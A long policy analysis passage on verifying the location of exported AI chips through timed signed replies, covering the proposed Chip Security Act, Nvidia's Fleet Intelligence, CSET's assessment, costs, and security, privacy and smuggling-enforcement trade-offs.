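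A chip can fail to respond to a location check for many innocent reasons. It may be broken, in storage or switched off. Data centre firewalls also normally block messages from unknown servers, so the owner has to let the landmarks' messages through before the check can work.

If a data centre has 8,000 accelerators and 1% of them fail to respond on any given day for innocent reasons, 80 chips will be missing from the daily check. If someone diverted another 80, the number would double and the verifier would probably notice, but an increase of five would be too small to distinguish from the normal daily variation. Over several weeks, however, most of the chips that were missing for innocent reasons would respond again, while the five diverted chips would not. Chips that the owner had replaced and thrown away would also stop responding, about 36 a year at the failure rate in the supercomputing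 study. The verifier would need the repair records to tell the diverted chips from the discarded ones.

A slow reply is almost as ambiguous as no reply. If an owner adds delay to hide a chip's location, the area where the chip could be can grow to cover the whole globe. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) treats such a result as a warning sign in itself. A fixed time limit handles this fairly well, because a late reply counts as no evidence. But an honest data centre with a poor connection could miss the limit every day.

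Chips already in use would need new firmware and software before they could support location checks. IAPS thinks the existing security modules in Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support the checks once updated. But an owner in China who bought smuggled chips has no reason to install the update. The checks would therefore miss most chips already smuggled into China and would mainly affect future sales, where they could be built into new chips.

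### Trusting the landmarks and the key

A landmark reports its own position and how quickly the chip's reply arrived. An error in either makes the result wrong, and one false report of a fast reply could be enough for a chip in China to pass the location check. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could move a chip's estimated position by about 700 kilometres.

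Errors can also be accidental. One of the 169 devices in the B200 test reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position. Alpay and Alpay could discard that result because it was inconsistent with the other 168. They could not have made this comparison with a single landmark in each city. Requiring fast replies to at least two landmarks under different operators would therefore be safer, even though one is enough in theory.

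The unsigned outline has landmarks measure the delays between them and uses the results, rather than the speed of light, to estimate how far a message can get in a given time. This gives tighter limits on the ordinary internet, but a private fibre line can be faster, so a chip connected to one could appear closer than it is. Using the speed of light in a vacuum avoids this error, but more chips will fail the check even though their reported locations are true.

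The key also needs protection, because anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer in the chip's place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this the main security issue. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia's public documents place the key on the die itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes stronger physical protection for future devices.

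In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. This is promising, but such tests can't show how well the method would work on millions of chips. If it confused one pair of GPUs in 10,000, it would probably look perfect in a test of two dozen GPUs, but in a population of a million, each GPU would have about 100 lookalikes.

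### Checking the chip instead of the server

Because the key is in the accelerator, the check identifies the accelerator itself, even after someone moves it to another machine, so labels and cases no longer matter much. In the Super Micro audit that prosecutors say was staged, the team should have been able to get 16,856 different signed replies, one for each accelerator. Non-working replicas could not have supplied any of them, and a genuine server missing two accelerators would have been two replies short.

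An accelerator usually can't contact a landmark by itself, so the server's main processor handles the connection. The unsigned outline requires that the processor only pass on messages the accelerator has signed, and that it have no way to copy the accelerator's credentials. As long as the accelerator signs within the timed exchange, the distance limit applies to the accelerator and not just to the processor.

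The chips that can respond to a location check differ from the chips that US law covers. An accelerator in a German hospital scanner could send a signed reply if the hospital connected it, even if the scanner were outside the EAR. A Huawei Ascend chip may be subject to the EAR, but a US verifier has no certified key for it.

Such a check reveals a chip's rough location to the landmark but gives it no access to the data the chip is processing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more private version in which the device contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, works out its own location and reports only that it is in a permitted area. In *Geographic Attestation Results*, Richardson (2026) has drafted a standard format for such results, whichever method produced them.

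Without a record of where a chip should be, the verifier can learn only that it is outside China. A fast reply to Singapore does not let the verifier tell whether the chip is in the licensed data centre in Johor or an unlicensed one nearby. But if the verifier knows that the chip belongs in Germany, the same reply shows that someone has moved it. That record would have to come from a registry of chips and owners, which does not yet exist.

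Even with a complete registry, a timed reply would not detect a breach of the remote computing rule. A data centre in Johor could rent a Chinese company 334 B200s, which is over BIS's threshold, and all of them would still reply from where they were supposed to be.

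## Whether to require location checks, and who should run them

The timing of a reply can show that an accelerator in Johor is not in China, but only if the owner installs the location-check software and lets the landmark server's messages through. US law does not yet require anyone to do either. A regulator could leave the checks to the market, make them a condition of export licences, or require them of the chip maker or the chips' owner. Congress is considering a bill that would make the Commerce Department choose among these options.

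### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. The original text, which Huizenga's office published as *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered products. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*.

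The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Secretary has a year instead of 180 days. Each covered product sent to or moved within a foreign country must have a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted it, but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

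The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits or inventories count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and timed signals. "Attestation" here presumably means a company's signed statement, not a chip's cryptographic proof. People usually describe the bill as a tracking mandate, which fits the 2025 text, but under the committee's version the department could apparently comply without using timed signals.

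Rehman, who has no legal background, rightly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. In the Super Micro case, defendants allegedly prepared replicas the day before an inspection. A yearly visit on a known date would give a dishonest owner much longer to prepare.

Sources also disagree about who picks the mechanism. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes companies as choosing the mechanism that suits them, with Commerce able to add others later. Rehman reads the committee's text as leaving the choice to Commerce. If companies choose, dishonest ones will pick the mechanism that is easiest to fake.

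The bill covers systems that contain the chips. The 2025 text lists export codes 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers and other products, and any successor or "substantially similar" codes. An eight-chip B200 server in 4A090 is therefore covered. If BIS classifies a server or board under 5A992.z because of its encryption, the owner could argue that the bill doesn't cover it, because 5A992.z is not listed and may not be similar enough to the codes that are. The H20 is outside the bill because it is outside 3A090. Unless negotiators have changed the definition, Congress should add the missing .z codes.

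If the covered product is a server, someone could also attach the mechanism to the server but not to the accelerators inside it. That would have the same weakness as serial-number labels, since the accelerators are what a smuggler wants. The department could prevent this by requiring a signed reply from every accelerator.

### Where the bill stands

Congress has not passed the Act as a standalone bill, and its best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) filed it as an amendment that begins with a government assessment of possible mechanisms, public consultation and incentives for industry to adopt them. The amendment refers to products illegally "diverted or accessed", so the assessment could extend to remote use.

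*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) reported on 15 July that senators would put the Act into their version of the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, MeriTalk reported, but the Senate's version was stuck.

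On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching the three bills to the final package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent the leaders needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that he had never before signalled support for them. The Act was not yet law on 7 December, when Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measures, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

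If Congress passed the March text before the end of the year, the requirement could begin as late as December 2027. At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, smugglers would move about 480,000 H100-equivalents to China in that time. Commerce could act before the one-year limit.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which is optional software that customers install on their servers. It collects data on each GPU's power use, temperature, utilisation and errors and groups the results by site, mainly to help customers find faults. Newsroom America reports that the software could also indicate which country the chips are in, and that Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling.

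However, a customer's own grouping by site is only a declaration. A timing feature that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing would provide better evidence. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the feature estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the tool as verifying the identity and location of products for BIS audits. Nvidia is also recruiting a chief compliance officer from outside, who will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. Its chief security officer and a new vice president for intelligence and national security will report to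 Huang.

The requirement makes a difference because a smuggler posing as a neocloud can no longer simply decline to install the software. But it is part of Nvidia's terms of sale. Nvidia can stop supplying a customer that breaks them, but it can't fine anyone, and it could drop the requirement next year. For the requirement to cover neoclouds that buy from server builders or resellers, those companies would have to pass it on.

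The announcement also leaves out many kinds of buyer. Janford Realtor, the Florida company in the Tampa case, was American and not a cloud company. Megaspeed probably would have counted as a neocloud, but the Japanese company through which Super Micro's co-founder allegedly wanted to place Megaspeed's order might not have.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public assessment of these options is CSET's, from September 2026. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judge each method on verifiability (roughly, whether an outsider can confirm the result), accuracy (whether the result is precise enough to matter), security (how hard it is to cheat) and repeatability (whether someone can repeat the check often).

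They conclude that timed replies and physical inspections are the most feasible methods, and prefer a central timing system backed by inspections to follow up leads. They judge timed replies more robust than other forms of geolocation, inventory tools, video inspections and mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends a chip to an inspector. They also find timed replies more cost-effective than physical inspections, increasingly so as more chips go into use.

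Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in checks higher than CSET does, giving random return requests the same "high" effectiveness rating as timed replies and site visits. The two groups are partly measuring different things. Returning a chip can provide strong evidence about that chip, but nobody could ask for 8,000 chips back every week. CSET's ranking makes more sense for routine monitoring, though a return request would still be useful when a particular chip has stopped replying.

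CSET is cautious about the overall benefit of location checks. It expects a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that "significant shortcomings" limit the checks' effectiveness and net value. It thinks the debate has paid these shortcomings too little attention. Timed replies could therefore stop little smuggling, despite the finding that they beat the alternatives.

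For regulators who decide to go ahead, CSET recommends:

- **A trial period:** each responsible company first chooses its own method, so that industry can develop and test several. BIS can then mandate the best or keep the choice open.
- **One body to report:** BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties would know where each chip should be and report any that is elsewhere, even after several resales.
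- **An outside operator:** a third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks and the servers that collect results, to avoid conflicts of interest.

The case for a single reporting body is strong. If the duty passes to each new owner, the record depends on every company in the chain reporting honestly, and a server sold through a distributor and two resellers could disappear from it at any of four points. With a central record, a missing report after a sale is itself a reason to ask questions.

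The trial period is riskier because a front company will choose a paper inventory and learn what BIS accepts, while companies that mean to obey the rules will test good methods. BIS could limit the damage by letting companies choose only methods that require a signed reply from each chip or a visit from an outside inspector.

### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for a five-year total of about $13 million to $64 million. The earlier IAPS paper estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The later estimate is presumably higher because it assumes a larger network. Both estimates are small compared with the $2.5 billion that one buyer in the Super Micro case spent on servers.

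Inspections make a useful comparison. At $3,000 a visit, Grunewald's private auditors would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips. A landmark network costs much the same whether it serves one million chips or ten:

| Accelerators covered | Inspections, per year | Landmarks, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $2.5 million | $2.5–12.5 million |
| 5 million | $12.6 million | $2.5–12.5 million |
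| 10 million | $25.2 million | $2.5–12.5 million |

On these numbers, timed replies become cheaper than visits at between one and five million accelerators, which fits CSET's view that they scale better. If a visit actually costs more than $3,000, timed replies become cheaper at a lower number.

The landmark cost estimates leave out the work of following up on chips that don't reply. Suppose the system covers a million accelerators and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, stop replying each month for no recorded reason. If those are spread over 100 sites, visiting every site costs $300,000 a month, or $3.6 million a year, which is more than the cheapest landmark network. BIS would also need staff to decide which cases to pursue, and it already had trouble keeping track of its checks in China and Hong Kong.

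### Whether it can be done

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

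Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's own actions are stronger evidence. It makes foreign neoclouds use a tool to verify the location of its chips, so it would be hard for it to argue that such a tool is impossible. Transformer also reports that Nvidia said its GPUs can already gather the necessary telemetry.

The association may still be right to call location checks "untested" on millions of chips and against owners who want to cheat, because the published tests involved a handful of cooperative machines. Nvidia also has more engineers and a more mature attestation system than a small chip designer. The bill partly addresses these concerns by requiring only what is "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, though a reluctant company could use that wording to argue that very little is feasible.

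Tech Policy Press also objects that a chip's location means little without context, because companies build chips into devices and install those in servers, often in opaque surroundings. These layers do not hinder the measurement itself, because the accelerator does the signing. But a location does not reveal who owns or rents the chip, which is a reason to keep ownership checks and audits of cloud companies alongside location checks.

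Some government and research data centres deliberately have no link to outside networks, so no landmark can reach them. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, points to on-site audits as the solution for these sites. BIS would have to approve each site as an exception, because otherwise smugglers could avoid location checks by claiming to have no connection.

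### Security holes and remote shutdown

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, including those of allied countries. This is a serious concern for chips in a hospital or a defence ministry. Any feature that accepts outside messages can contain a flaw, and the same flaw would be in millions of chips.

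The size of the risk depends on the design. For a timed reply, the chip only has to receive a random number and return a signature, using a security feature it already has. The data centre can start the exchange itself, so it doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming connections. Fleet Intelligence collects much more data than it needs to establish location, and its software on the server is a more attractive target for attackers. The central registry would also be an attractive target, because a thief or a hostile government could use it to find the world's most valuable computers.

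Remote shutdown is a separate worry. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce therefore could not use the Act to demand a kill switch, but the clause does not stop a manufacturer from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

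Foster has said he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require companies to hold licences to operate advanced GPUs. If a chip had to receive its licence electronically, it might stop working when the licence ran out. Critics therefore have some reason to see location checks as a first step towards remote shutdown. A direct ban on remote shutdown would address this objection better than a rule about how to read the Act, and it would not impair the location system.

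### China's objections

The bill had caused trouble for Nvidia in China within three months of its introduction. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and soon published a statement with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

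The regulator produced no public evidence of a backdoor, and the Act's list of codes would not cover the H20. Beijing also had an interest in steering buyers towards Huawei. But the episode showed that a bill can affect sales before it becomes law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports a broader protest in July 2026, when senators moved to put the three bills into the defence package.

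An American regulator can give this objection little weight for chips that are barred from export to China. It matters more for chips that BIS is willing to license, such as the H200, because Chinese customers may refuse a product that reports its location to an American company.

### Lost sales and privacy

Most of the Chinese revenue that tracking could endanger is already gone. Faisal writes that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the latest quarter. Those chips presumably fall below the bill's thresholds, but Beijing may not care about the difference between them and the chips the bill covers.

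Customers elsewhere could also prefer hardware that doesn't report its location to the US government. A Gulf or European data centre operator may accept a check now to get the fastest chips, then look for a supplier that doesn't require one later. For now it has few alternatives, since AMD's most advanced chips would be subject to the same law and Huawei can't make enough for its home market. The risk to sales grows if a foreign competitor catches up, so it would be sensible to keep the check as unobtrusive as possible.

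Location checks could also reduce Nvidia's sales of chips that end up being smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 280,000 chips to China in 2025. At an illustrative $30,000 each, those chips were worth $8.4 billion. An effective check would reduce Nvidia's revenue when chips are plentiful, but not when they are scarce, because Nvidia could then sell the same chips to other customers. Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, so the company and its critics now agree that the trade exists.

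Privacy is easier to deal with, because a timed reply does not expose the data on the chip. The CAIS Action Fund points out that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. But a competitor could tell from a regular record of utilisation when a company was training a large model. The operator of a location system should therefore collect only the chip's identity, the time and the delay, and leave the rest of the telemetry with the customer.

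### Four designs and one warehouse

The Super Micro case is a good test of who should carry the duty, because the buyer's executives and people inside the seller were allegedly both in on the scheme. This table assumes that the technology had been ready in 2025:

| Design | Would it have applied? | What it would have revealed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tool | Only if the buyer agreed | Probably nothing | The buyer can decline |
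| Licence condition | Probably not in 2025, when most of South-East Asia needed no licence | Missing replies, if BIS had set a deadline | Buyers in countries that need no licence |
| Duty on the chip maker | Yes | Missing replies, reported by Nvidia | Nvidia profits from the sales |
| Duty on the owner | Yes | A missing or false report | The owner was allegedly part of the scheme |

The voluntary tool fails here because the people who would have had to install it had the most to hide. It could have helped indirectly, since a large buyer who refused it would stand out if nearly every honest data centre used it.

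Under the mandatory designs, how early BIS would get a warning depends on the deadline for an accelerator's first signed reply. Prosecutors say that $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If every accelerator had been required to reply within 30 days of delivery, the first of these servers would have become overdue in late May, and all of them by mid-June. BIS could then have had a warning two months before Super Micro's own audit in August and six months before the Commerce Department's inspection in December.

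The warning would still have come too late for those servers, because all three weeks of shipments fall within the 30-day allowance, but it could have stopped later orders. If the buyer had also diverted servers in 2024, the missed replies would have begun before any of the $510 million in servers shipped. An owner could pass a single check and then move the server, so the checks would have to continue.

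The buyer would no doubt have had an explanation, such as a delay in connecting the power, but it would have become less believable the longer thousands of accelerators went without responding to location checks.

BIS can act without a new law by making regular timed replies a condition of the licences that Malaysian-owned and Singaporean-owned data centres now need. This is the quickest way to begin, but it would miss American-owned operators in those countries and ordinary buyers in Japan, which the Chip Security Act would cover.

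Requiring owners to run location checks rightly makes them pay for the software, but they should not be the ones reporting the results. Foreign owners are also hard to punish. The requirement works tolerably if owners must keep the chips connected and the chips' replies go directly to someone else.

If the chip maker had to run the location checks, they would not depend on the honesty of the buyer or the server builder's employees. But Nvidia cannot follow a chip through resales by itself, so the law would have to make server builders and resellers report each sale to it. Nvidia would also have to report problems with its own customers. It put Megaspeed on its no-sell list only after the government asked for its records, which suggests it might be slow to report them.

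### Who should receive the replies

Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip manufacturers set up the landmarks and that BIS ask exporters or end users to start the checks. CSET wants an outside operator. Nvidia's plan, which uses its own servers, is closer to Avellar and Grunewald's. It could start sooner, because BIS has no system for accrediting an independent operator and would need time to build one.

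Speed is a good enough reason to let Nvidia start the location checks, but not to let it keep the only copy of the results. BIS could require Nvidia to pass on every signed reply and its measured delay, unfiltered, so that an outsider can recalculate the chip's distance from the landmark. A second landmark, run by another operator, would still have to confirm Nvidia's timings, because the chip's signature does not prove when a landmark received the reply.

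The outside operator would eventually run the landmarks and the registry, while Nvidia and AMD continued to certify their chips' keys. BIS should appoint the operator and cover its costs with a fee on each accelerator. A cost of $12.5 million a year, spread over a million accelerators, would make the fee $12.50 per chip. If the chip makers hired the operator, it would have a reason to overlook missing servers because they could replace it, just as an importer can replace its auditor.
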